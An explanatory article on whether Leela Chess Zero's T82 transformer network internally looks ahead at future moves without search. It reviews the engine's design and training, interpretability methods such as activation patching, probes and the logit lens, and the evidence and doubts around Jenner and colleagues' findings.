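# Do AlphaZero-style chess networks look ahead without search?

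## The chess network, its training and the methods used to study it

An AlphaZero-style chess engine picks its moves by pairing a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search plays out candidate moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and combines the outputs. The AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero in 2017. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers build and train, follows the same design.

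Without the search, the network still plays well. It evaluates a position in a single run (a forward pass), which goes through a fixed number of processing layers and explores no other position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) places its play clearly below that of the best humans but far above that of most amateurs. Researchers disagree about how one pass can achieve this. Some argue that the network works out future moves internally and uses them to choose the current one. Others argue that it recognises patterns, learned from a very large number of games, that usually come before a successful sequence of moves. An intermediate view is that the network does compute future moves, but other learned preferences sometimes overrule the result.

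Most of the evidence comes from one of Leela Chess Zero's networks, T82-768x15x24h (T82), and from tactical puzzles that researchers selected for their difficulty. Findings about T82 on these puzzles may not apply to ordinary positions or other networks. Below, "Leela" means T82 without search, and "the full engine" means the network and search together. A "move" is one turn by one player, so the 3rd move of a sequence is the first player's second turn. The principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides from a given position.

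### How the engine divides the work

Traditional chess programs searched enormous numbers of positions and evaluated them with features that human experts had designed and tuned. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the handcrafted evaluation with a network that maps a position s to a pair (p, v), where p is the list of move probabilities and v is the expected result. In engines of this type, the part of the network that outputs p is called the policy head, and the part that outputs v is called the value head. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second, against 70 million for the traditional engine Stockfish, so it relied heavily on the network to direct the search to the right positions.

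The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree of positions whose root is the position on the board. Each iteration follows moves down from the root until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position and outputs move probabilities and a value estimate. The probabilities become the starting weights for the moves available there, and the search averages the value estimate into the record of every move on the path from the root.

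Silver and colleagues describe the rule for choosing a path in words: prefer moves with few visits so far, a high probability and a high value. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, write out the version that Leela's full engine uses. In position s, the search follows the move a that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the mean of all evaluations below move a. Each evaluation is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, and its sign flips at every move because the two players have opposite goals. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the policy head gave to the move. N(s,a) counts the visits to that move, N(s) is the total over all moves in the position, and c is a factor that grows slowly as visits accumulate. An unvisited move has no mean yet, so the engine uses a default value.

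To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits below some position. A quiet developing move has a prior of 0.60, a mean value of 0.10 and 79 visits, so its score is 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 × 10/80 = 0.25. A knight sacrifice has a prior of only 0.05, but it has a mean value of 0.30 and 9 visits, so its score is 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/10 = 0.40. The next iteration therefore goes to the sacrifice. If the good values continue, the sacrifice will eventually have more visits than the quiet move. Early in a search, the prior dominates, and a move to which the policy head gives almost no probability can go unvisited for a long time.

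MCTS scores a position by averaging the evaluations in its subtree, whereas traditional engines score it by the best line against best replies. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, while the traditional method passes the largest error up to the root. In play, the full engine makes the move with the most visits at the root.

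### What the network learns from

AlphaZero started from random parameters and knew only the rules. For every move of a training game, the current network guided a search of 800 simulations, with some random noise on the priors at the root so that unlikely moves also got a hearing. The visit counts at the root, scaled to sum to one, form a distribution π over the legal moves, and AlphaZero picked its move from that distribution. When the game ended, its result z was −1, 0 or +1. Each position thus came with two targets, the visit distribution for the policy head and the game result for the value head, and training adjusted the parameters θ to reduce the loss

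(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term of the training loss penalises errors in predicting the game's result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and those from the policy head, and the last penalises large parameters. The updated network then guided the searches in the next games. For chess, AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 44 million games.

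The cross-entropy term trains the network to match the results of search. Suppose the knight sacrifice ends up with 720 of 800 visits. Its target is then 0.90, while the policy head gave it 0.05. For this loss, the gradient on a move's logit (the raw score from which the network computes a probability) is p − π, here 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85, so the update sharply raises the sacrifice's probability and lowers those of its rivals. During the update, the network receives the same position it would get in play and has one forward pass to produce its output. To do well across many such positions, it has to produce from the position alone a result that took the search several hundred evaluations. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as distilling the outcome of search back into the network that guides it. Better priors then let the next search reach further, which changes the target again.

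However, this pressure applies only to the output. A network that derives the sacrifice by working through the replies and one that recognises a familiar arrangement of pieces incur the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Stored arrangements probably serve well in positions that recur in similar form over millions of games, while working out lines is probably more useful in unfamiliar ones. But a method's usefulness doesn't establish that a particular network uses it, so finding out requires examining the network's internal state.

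Unlike AlphaZero, T82 did not learn from games that it had played itself, as Jenner and colleagues note. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on search games that an earlier model had produced. The Leela Chess Zero project keeps game generation and training separate, with volunteers' computers generating self-play games and a central server training on them. T82 had the usual training targets, visit counts for the policy head and final results for the value head, and Jenner and colleagues regard the objective as similar to AlphaZero's. The objective therefore still rewards reproducing search in one pass, but T82's own priors did not shape the searches it learned from. It learned whatever it computes about future moves by imitating the results of searches that another network had guided.

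### The network T82

AlphaZero and the older Leela networks were convolutional, meaning that in each layer a square exchanges information only with its neighbours. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that information about the piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps from square to square to reach a1. This made the networks weaker at long-range tactics. T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each word or word fragment, and any square can receive information from any other within a single layer.

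The last part of the network's name gives its dimensions. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which 15 layers revise in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square (the query) takes from the other (the key). With 64 squares, each head computes 4,096 weights, and the whole network computes about 1.5 million. After the attention step, a small feed-forward network, 1,024 units wide, processes each square separately. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues count approximately 95 million. By either count, T82 is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

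Attention in T82 runs in both directions, so the squares g6 and h4 can each take information from the other. In a GPT-type language model, a token can draw only on tokens that precede it, but the squares of a chessboard have no such order. The feed-forward step processes each square separately, so information moves between squares only through attention. This makes the network easier to study than most, because researchers can ask which square holds a piece of information and which head moves it.

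The input for each square records the piece on it, along with castling rights and similar facts. It also includes a 64-number code marking the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so part of the geometry of chess is available before the first layer. The board is always shown from the perspective of the player to move, so the network does not have to learn everything separately for White and Black.

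The policy head computes a source vector and a target vector for every square. The logit for a move is the product of the source vector of the square the piece leaves and the target vector of the square it lands on. This gives a 64 × 64 grid of logits, with some extra computation for pawn promotion. The head then removes the illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities. Because a move's logit depends only on the final activations of two squares, Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that if the network stores its present move on the squares involved, it may store future moves on their squares too. This became their main hypothesis. The value head uses the same 15 layers and outputs probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for this head, probably because the two heads share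 these layers.

Unlike an ordinary transformer, T82 has a component that the Leela developers call smolgen, which lets the whole position influence how strongly squares attend to each other. For example, distant squares matter less to one another in a blocked position than in an open one. In the version the developers describe, smolgen compresses each square to 32 numbers, joins these into one long vector and reduces that to 256 numbers. It then uses these to generate 4,096 additions to the attention scores for every head. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a module of the same design under the name Geometric Attention Bias. Smolgen makes it harder for researchers studying look-ahead to explain why a head attends where it does, but they can still measure or change the resulting attention weights. Jenner and colleagues mostly set aside the question of where these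 weights come from.

Researchers have used two slightly different copies of T82. The original network takes as input the current position and the seven before it. Good play rarely requires this history, but it complicates experiments that alter a position, because the experimenter would have to invent a matching history. Jenner and colleagues first tried replacing the history with blanks or repeats of the current position. This usually barely changed the output, but sometimes changed it a lot for reasons they could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to behave the same with or without the history, and found that the new copy was as strong as the original. Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original network, with the real history from the games their puzzles came from.

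T82 was the strongest network the Leela project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* now ranks it below the newer BT3 and BT4, which are also transformers.

### Look-ahead, internal search and multi-move patterns

A puzzle from Jenner and colleagues helps distinguish the competing claims. White is to move and can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first two moves land on the same square, g6, because Black captures the piece that just moved. Puzzles with this pattern are called same-square puzzles. The rook's destination, h4, is the 3rd move target square. Leela solves this puzzle, but saying that it "saw" the mate could mean at least three different things.

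Look-ahead means that the network represents future moves in a line and uses them to choose its current move. In the puzzle, the network's internal state would have to represent the rook's later move to h4, and this representation would have to contribute to the high probability the network gives the knight move.

Internal search is a stronger claim than look-ahead because it also requires the network to compare several possible lines, such as the knight sacrifice and a different attacking try, or two different Black defences. This is closer to what MCTS does, although a network with 15 layers has only 15 rounds to pass information between squares and can't add more for a hard position. Jenner and colleagues draw the same distinction and say they tested for look-ahead along a single line but didn't examine whether Leela compares lines.

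A multi-move pattern is a stored configuration of pieces that signals a good first move because of what usually follows. A knight within reach of g6, a pawn that can capture there and a rook with access to the h-file might form one. If such positions were common in the training games and the search repeatedly returned the knight move, the network could learn to output that move without working out the capture or the mate that follows. This pattern is richer than a simple rule of thumb because its value depends on a whole sequence of moves. Jenner and colleagues give the knight fork (an attack by one knight on two pieces at once) as a case that a network could recognize from its geometry alone.

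Internal search implies look-ahead, but finding look-ahead is only weak evidence of internal search. Look-ahead and multi-move patterns are rival explanations of the same move in the same position, but a network could easily rely on look-ahead in some positions and on patterns in others. Jenner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The network's choice of the correct move doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the knight move. Evidence from inside the network can also be ambiguous. The rook's access to h4 is part of both the stored configuration and the line, so evidence that the network depends on h4 does not by itself show which one it uses.

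### Methods for looking inside the network

Activation patching measures how much the network's output depends on one part of its internal state. In the knight puzzle, the experimenter takes the original position (the clean position) and makes a copy with one small change, here on h6, that spoils the knight move (the corrupted position). The experimenter runs the network on both and records the activations, then runs it on the clean position again. This time, at one chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the 768 numbers on a single square, say h4, with those from the corrupted run, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the probability of the knight move falls, the activations on h4 carried information that differs between the two positions and that the output depended on. Repeating this for every square and layer maps where such information is located. In this puzzle, Jenner and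 colleagues found the largest effect on h6 in an early layer, on h4 in a middle layer and on g6 in a late one.

The result depends heavily on how the position is corrupted. An obvious change, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks g6, would affect almost any method of choosing moves. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or relocating another piece. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while hardly affecting the output of a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. This filter is meant to select changes that matter for reasons shallow rules don't capture, but it guarantees only that the small network doesn't capture them. A large network might store many subtle patterns that a small one has no room for.

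Researchers usually express the size of an effect as a log-odds reduction, which is how much the intervention lowers a move's log-odds. A move with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)). Jenner and colleagues report an average reduction of 1.88 for patching the 3rd move target square in layer 10. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 13%. The log-odds would fall from 0 to −1.88, which corresponds to odds of e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153 and a probability of 0.153/1.153 ≈ 0.13.

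The same reduction in log-odds changes the probability by very different amounts depending on where it starts. A move at 90% falls to about 58% and remains the network's top choice, while a move at 99% falls only to about 94%. Log-odds are useful because a change of a given strength counts the same anywhere in this range, but a large average reduction does not mean that the network switched to another move in most positions.

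In ablation, the experimenter sets part of the network's computation to zero and observes how the output changes. Zeroing one attention weight is easy to interpret, because it stops one square from receiving information from another through that head. In the knight puzzle, for instance, one could zero the weight through which g6 takes information from h4 in a given head and leave that head's other 4,095 weights alone. Sandmann and colleagues zeroed a single weight in a different mate-in-two position, in head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), which often carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. The probability of the correct move dropped from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds reduction of 1.79, which is nearly as large as the one in the worked example above. A useful control is to zero all the other weights in the head together and check whether this does less damage. Zeroing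 larger components is harder to interpret, since it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce. Patching is less prone to this problem because its replacement values come from an actual run, although the combination of the two runs is still artificial.

A probe tests whether a particular piece of information is present in the activations. It is a small classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train on recorded activations while leaving the network unchanged. For the knight puzzle, the probe that Jenner and colleagues designed would receive the 1st move target square, g6, and have to name the 3rd move target square. It gives every square y on the board the score

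(U h(y)) · (V h(g6))

where h(y) stands for the 768 activations on square y, and U and V are two matrices that the probe learns. The probe is right if h4 gets the highest score. Jenner and colleagues trained such probes on 70% of their puzzles and tested them on the remaining 30%, with a separate pair of matrices for the square from which the piece departs.

Any probe may solve the task itself. The activations contain the whole position in some form, and a powerful enough classifier could work out the rook move from that. Researchers limit this risk by keeping the probe simple and by training an identical probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, which receives the same board but has learned nothing. The probe's extra accuracy on the trained network reflects what that network has learned. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the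 network uses it, so researchers combine probes with patching and ablation.

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. Normally, the experimenter sends the activations after that layer straight to the output head. The method needs an adjustment for T82, because T82 rescales its activations after every attention and feed-forward step, and its policy head works with activations that have gone through all of those rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling steps. They then passed the resulting activations for all 64 squares to the unmodified policy head and obtained a complete set of move probabilities for each layer. The procedure adds no trained parameters.

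One of their examples is a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g3. Before the first layer, the lens gives queen moves. It gives captures in the early layers and checks by layer 9, and at layer 12 a quiet rook move ranks first. The knight sacrifice ranks first only in the final output, and every earlier top-ranked move shown in the example would have lost. The sequence resembles a series of increasingly refined chess heuristics, which would be unlikely if the lens produced only noise. However, the lens shows what the policy head outputs when it receives unfinished activations, so a move missing from the lens at layer 9 may already be represented there in a form that the policy head cannot convert into a high probability.

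## The case for look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues make the main case that Leela looks ahead, using the knight puzzle as their running example. They argue that Leela internally represents the mating rook move to h4, and that this representation helps raise the probability of the knight sacrifice on g6.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* gives reasons to expect either answer. Human players and hand-written engines consider future moves to play this well, so a network of similar strength might too. But the paper also cites earlier findings that networks with Leela's general structure tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and improve their answer a little with each layer. Such a network could play strongly by using many heuristics, without ever representing a future move.

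Erik Jenner and his colleagues use a broad working definition of look-ahead. In an interview with Filan on episode 38.3 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Jenner said they would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network. They settled for look-ahead, a term that covers at least two procedures. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate with the rook on h4 and work back to the knight move that prepares it. Or it might start from the knight move as a candidate, work out the best follow-up, and judge the candidate by the result. Jenner said the experiments do not distinguish between these procedures.

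The idea becomes testable if we hypothesize that Leela stores a future move on the squares the move involves. If that is right, the activations on h4 should affect the output much more than those on an ordinary square. Some part of the network should carry information from h4 to g6, where it can influence the knight move, and a simple classifier should be able to pick out h4 from the activations. Jenner and colleagues tested all three predictions, but first they needed positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter.

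### How the authors selected the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Software generates these puzzles from games between people. In each one, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and the data include the principal variation. They used only those with a principal variation of at least three moves, so that there was always a 3rd move to look for.

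They then removed the puzzles that were too easy, using Little Demon 2, the small convolutional network they later used to screen the altered positions. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. The knight puzzle therefore qualifies only if the network gives no more than 10% to the knight move in the starting position and no more than 10% to the rook move after the capture.

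Leela itself had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, which guarantees that its top choice is the correct move. Finally, the small network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply (the 2nd move), here the pawn's capture on g6. Without this condition, Black might have two reasonable replies that call for different follow-ups, and there would be no single 3rd move to look for.

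About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others failed because the small network could solve them. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles.

Lichess also publishes difficulty ratings, which it calculates from human players' attempts. Jenner and colleagues preferred the small network because it measures what is difficult for networks, which may differ from what is difficult for people. They kept only solved puzzles because all their methods check whether Leela represents one particular line. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing an incorrect line, but there are many of those and the experimenters would not know which to look for.

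They chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles by hand, and they write that they did not tune the procedure on their experimental results. However, the idea of filtering seems to have come from early results. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the first experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave a few promising results, but they were noisy and the effects were often small. He thought many of the puzzles were too easy to solve by pattern matching. Once the team discarded every puzzle the small network could solve, the results immediately became cleaner. It is reasonable to study a mechanism where it is easiest to see, but the average effects describe only the selected puzzles and would almost certainly be smaller on the full Lichess set.

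### How they altered the positions

Activation patching requires a second version of each position in which the knight move no longer works. According to Jenner, the team at first took another position at random from the dataset, but the two positions differed in so many ways that many parts of the network appeared to matter. Making small changes by hand gave more useful results, as long as the changes affected the best move for a non-obvious reason. The team then used the small network to find such changes automatically.

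Jenner and colleagues dropped candidate changes that produced an illegal position and applied several tests to the rest. Leela's probability for the best move had to fall from at least 50%, which the puzzle filter guarantees, to below 10%, a drop of at least 2.2 in log-odds. The small network's log-odds for the same move could fall by no more than 0.2. If the small network gave the knight move 5% in the original position, it had to give that move at least about 4.1% in the altered one.

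Jenner and colleagues also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player to move, which they defined as increasing the gap between Leela's win and loss probabilities by more than 0.1. For example, putting the enemy queen on a square where White can capture it would lower the probability of the knight move, but only because a better move had appeared. From the remaining candidates, they picked the one that changed the small network's move probabilities the least, judged by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

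The result is two positions that the small network treats almost identically, while Leela plays the knight move in one and almost rules it out in the other. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, a square on the file where the rook gives mate. The differences between Leela's two runs should therefore relate to something Leela computes and the small network does not, whether that is look-ahead or a more detailed pattern.

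### The square where the rook will land

Information about the change on h6 has to reach g6 or the square the knight leaves to affect the logit for the knight move. Attention can carry it there in a single layer, so the architecture does not require it to pass through h4.

The averages for the whole dataset show a shift similar to the one from h6 to h4 to g6 that patching reveals in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues expected the altered square to matter in the early layers, because it is the only source of the difference, and the 1st move's target square to matter in the late layers, because it feeds directly into the output. They did not expect the 3rd move's target square to stand out in the middle layers.

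The log-odds reduction for the 3rd move target square in layer 10 averages 1.88 ± 0.04 (two standard errors), enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. Averaged over all puzzles, these maxima came to only 0.55 ± 0.01, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

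This comparison favors the control, because the control uses whichever of the 61 squares matters most in each puzzle, while the principal variation fixes the 3rd move target square in advance. The 3rd move target square still has more than three times the effect. In the interview with Filan, Jenner argued from this comparison that these squares are unlikely to matter just because they are heuristically important. However, a stored pattern could depend on h4 too, so patching does not show how Leela got the information there.

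The overall pattern was the same when Jenner and colleagues instead recorded the value head's log-odds of a win. This suggests that the information on h4 concerns more than which move to output, since without it Leela also rates White's position lower. The result is not independent confirmation, however, because the policy and value heads share their layers.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

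If the information on h4 influences the knight move, some attention head has to carry it towards g6. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads, one at a time. One head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

Jenner and colleagues then looked at which squares this head connects. In many puzzles, the target square of the first move takes information from the target square of the third move with a large weight. In the knight puzzle, this would mean that g6 takes information from h4. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this weight is larger than the other 4,095 weights in the head. If every weight were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one. The network still computes from the first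 layer to the last.

A large weight does not prove that the information matters, so they set this one weight to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 together had a much smaller effect, so the output is not simply sensitive to any disturbance of this head.

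L12H12's position in the network also fits the patching results. The 3rd move target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move target square becomes more important after layer 12, so L12H12 is in the right place to produce that shift. But its importance varies greatly from puzzle to puzzle. Removing this connection has an effect above 1.5 in somewhat more than a tenth of the dataset and a smaller effect in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues call the connection crucial in "a substantial fraction" of positions and acknowledge that other heads may also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

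A different group of heads, which Jenner and colleagues call piece movement heads, seems to help with the consequences of the 3rd move. In these heads, each square attends mainly to the squares that one type of piece could reach from it. A knight on f3 could jump to g5 or e5, for instance, so in a knight head f3 exchanges information with those squares. By inspecting attention weights in random positions, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which together make up more than a fifth of all the heads in the network and are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers.

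There were weaker signs of heads for other pieces, and the paper leaves those heads out. Few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move, which makes king heads hard to study. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and separate heads seem to handle the two. Leela has at most a handful of queen heads, probably because it treats a queen mainly as a rook and a bishop combined.

If Leela represents a rook on h4 and needs to work out what the rook would do there, the rook heads would be a natural way to do it, since they connect h4 to the squares along its rank and file. To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from flowing out of the 3rd move target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move. In the knight puzzle, this means zeroing every weight through which information moves from h4 to other squares in the 29 rook heads, except for the connection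 between h4 and d4, the square the rook comes from. Leela should then still be able to represent the rook's move but not what follows from it, in this case checkmate.

The knight puzzle only illustrates the experiment's design, because its principal variation ends with the rook move. The experiment itself used puzzles with longer variations, in which the 3rd move has consequences that still need working out. In 60% of these puzzles, the intervention lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads of other piece types, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect.

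These controls show that the effect is specific to both the square and the type of piece. The 60% figure is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, though, because blocking h4 in 29 rook heads removes more than 1,800 attention weights across the network, compared with a single weight in L12H12. The result is also harder to interpret. As Jenner and colleagues note, rook heads presumably serve simpler purposes as well, such as registering which squares a rook on the board attacks now. Blocking them could remove some of this information along with any information about future moves.

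### Reading the third move from the activations

The interventions show that Leela depends on certain squares and connections, but they do not show that it represents the 3rd move as such. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained probes. They copied the design from L12H12, which determines how strongly g6 attends to h4 by multiplying the activations of the two squares by learned matrices and comparing the results. The probe does the same with matrices of its own. If t₁ is the target square of the 1st move and t₃ that of the 3rd, the probability it gives to square y is

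Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c )

Here h, U and V are as before, c is a learned bias, and the softmax converts the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe is called bilinear because each score is linear in either square's activations when the other's are held fixed. The experimenter can read t₁ from Leela's output.

U and V each have 32 rows and 768 columns, so the probe has only about 49,000 parameters. Jenner and colleagues chose 32 rows to match the number of attention heads, and other sizes worked about equally well. The separate probe for the square the piece leaves was given the true target square of the third move during training, but in testing it used the first probe's prediction.

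The authors trained a separate probe for each layer to predict the target square of the third move. Accuracy mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters. Random guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, so a probe can evidently learn something from the board alone, perhaps that some squares and arrangements of pieces are more common in these puzzles. The remaining 77 percentage points depend on what Leela learned in training.

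The probe's 92% accuracy is high partly because of how the puzzles were selected. Leela solves every one, the opponent's reply is predictable, and only one follow-up wins. In ordinary positions, the 3rd move often depends on a reply that nobody could predict with confidence, so no probe could do nearly as well. Jenner and colleagues say that the selection makes such accuracy possible in principle, but does not by itself explain how a simple probe achieves it.

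In the interview with Filan, Jenner acknowledged that the probe shows only a correlation, and that the interventions are causal but take some interpretation to connect to look-ahead at all. The argument therefore relies on the two together.

A more direct test would be to change the representation that the probe finds and see whether Leela's move changes accordingly. The team tried a simple version of this, and Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damaged Leela's play, but that random changes did similar damage. He also said they had no result in which adding a vector from the probe changed Leela's move. So although Leela's activations encode the 3rd move and its output depends on the same square, the team did not show that the network uses the encoding the probe reads.

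### Results that fit the argument less well

A network that works through the line in the knight puzzle should also represent Black's capture on g6, because there is no mate on h4 without it. This can't be checked in the knight puzzle itself, since the first two moves land on the same square. But in puzzles where the squares differ, Jenner and colleagues found that patching the 2nd move's target square had a much smaller effect than patching the 3rd move's.

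"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" offers two possible explanations. The reply may be too obvious to require much computation, which is plausible because the filter keeps only puzzles in which the small network predicts it. Or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. If Black had some weaker reply instead of the capture, White would be at least as well off, so the knight move would still be good. The result may also reflect a limit of patching, which can detect only information that differs between the original and altered positions. If Black's natural reply is to take the knight in both, patching will miss it, however much Leela relies on it.

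There is some evidence that Leela represents the opponent's reply. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) ran similar experiments on the same network and puzzles. He also found no significant direct effect for the opponent's moves, but his probes indicated that the activations contain information about them. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, though his team did not study it systematically. The missing effect is therefore more a gap in the causal evidence than a finding against look-ahead. But it means that the experiments have traced only the player's own moves, not the full sequence of move, reply and follow-up.

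Jenner and colleagues had guessed that Leela might store a move on either the square the piece leaves or the one it moves to, but Leela seems to use mainly the target square. In the example, it would store the rook's move on h4 and hardly at all on d4. The same is true of the present move, even though its logit depends on both squares, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why.

The most serious complication is that filtering changed the mix of puzzles. The first two moves share a target square in 47% of the original Lichess puzzles but in 83% of those that remain after filtering. These percentages imply that a same-square puzzle was roughly five times as likely as any other to pass the filter. Same-square puzzles often begin with a sacrifice, like that of the knight on g6, and the small network probably does especially badly on sacrifices. The averages for the whole filtered dataset therefore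 mostly reflect positions in which the opponent captures the piece that just moved.

Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17%, about 3,800 puzzles, separately. Nearly all the effects were weaker there, but most kept the same general pattern. The 3rd move target square still stood out in patching, blocking the piece movement heads still had a larger effect than the controls, and the probe still did far better on the trained network than on the random one.

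In the puzzles with different squares, zeroing L12H12's connection from the 3rd move target square to the 1st did less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights, the reverse of the result for the whole dataset. Patching the head also had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may do something else in these positions. Cruz found the same division when he sorted three-move puzzles by target square. L12H12 was the most important head when only the first two moves shared a square. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. When all three moves landed on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more.

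L12H12 provides the clearest evidence that information about a later move reaches the square of an earlier one, but only for one family of tactics. No one has identified a head with the same role in other puzzles. Several heads might share this role, in which case patching them one at a time would show little, or Leela might choose its move in some other way.

The purpose of the connection is also uncertain in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square. Information moving from h4 to g6 could help the network choose White's knight move to g6, but it could equally help it assess Black's capture there. Jenner and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities using puzzles where the two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, cutting the connection from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 2nd had even less effect than cutting the connection to that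 of the 1st, so they conclude that the square of the 1st move is probably the important one. But L12H12 seems to work differently in those puzzles, so the test provides little evidence about what the head does in the knight puzzle.

Finally, the effects are uneven even within the filtered dataset. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but in some puzzles the interventions have practically no effect. The team examined some of these puzzles by hand and usually found a reasonable explanation. Jenner added that these explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers, and called the inconsistency one of the main reasons for scepticism.

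### What the authors claim and what they leave open

Jenner and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Both versions report the same main experiments and numbers. The preprint covers only the policy network, while the revision adds results for the value head, including the finding that attention head L14H3 matters a great deal for the evaluation but not for the choice of move. The revision also explains why the authors left out king, queen and pawn heads.

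The wording of the conclusion also changed, from "an existence proof of learned look-ahead in neural networks" in the preprint to "clear evidence" of it in the conference version. An existence proof needs only one network and a few positions, but it must exclude every other explanation for those positions. "Clear evidence" better describes results that depend on interpreting what an intervention does. The body of both versions says that the results "strongly suggest" that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions.

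Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three analyses on puzzles that an intermediate layer of Leela solves but the final output does not. They found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The original results are therefore unlikely to have resulted from quirks in the first team's code or choice of puzzles, but the interpretation is no more certain because both studies used the same methods and network.

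Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe precisely how Leela looks ahead. They know that h4 matters, that L12H12 often connects it to g6, and that rook heads contribute, but not the full procedure that turns a board into a represented rook move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill this gap by breaking down a Leela network's computations into simpler components. Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, although Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does. They add that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, so networks trained for other tasks may not learn it.

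The choice of positions is the main limit on how much these findings explain Leela's strength. In a comment on his post, Jenner wrote that, anecdotally, the mechanisms were "much less prevalent in random states". He also noted that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. When Filan asked what happens in positions where the experiments detect no look-ahead, Jenner guessed that some is always going on, because a network probably has difficulty switching off part of its computation entirely. He suggested that in many positions heuristics already settle the move, and Leela would choose the same one if the look-ahead were removed.

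## The case for learned multi-move patterns

In 2024, a chess player writing as p.b. on LessWrong, where Jenner had posted about the project, argued that learned patterns could explain the network's play even in the tactical positions Jenner's team had selected. The player accepts the experimental results but disputes what they show.

In the comments below the post by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. suggests that Leela recognises positions in which a particular tactic works. The pattern for the knight sacrifice would include the squares around g6, the rook's access to h4, and anything that could spoil the mate there.

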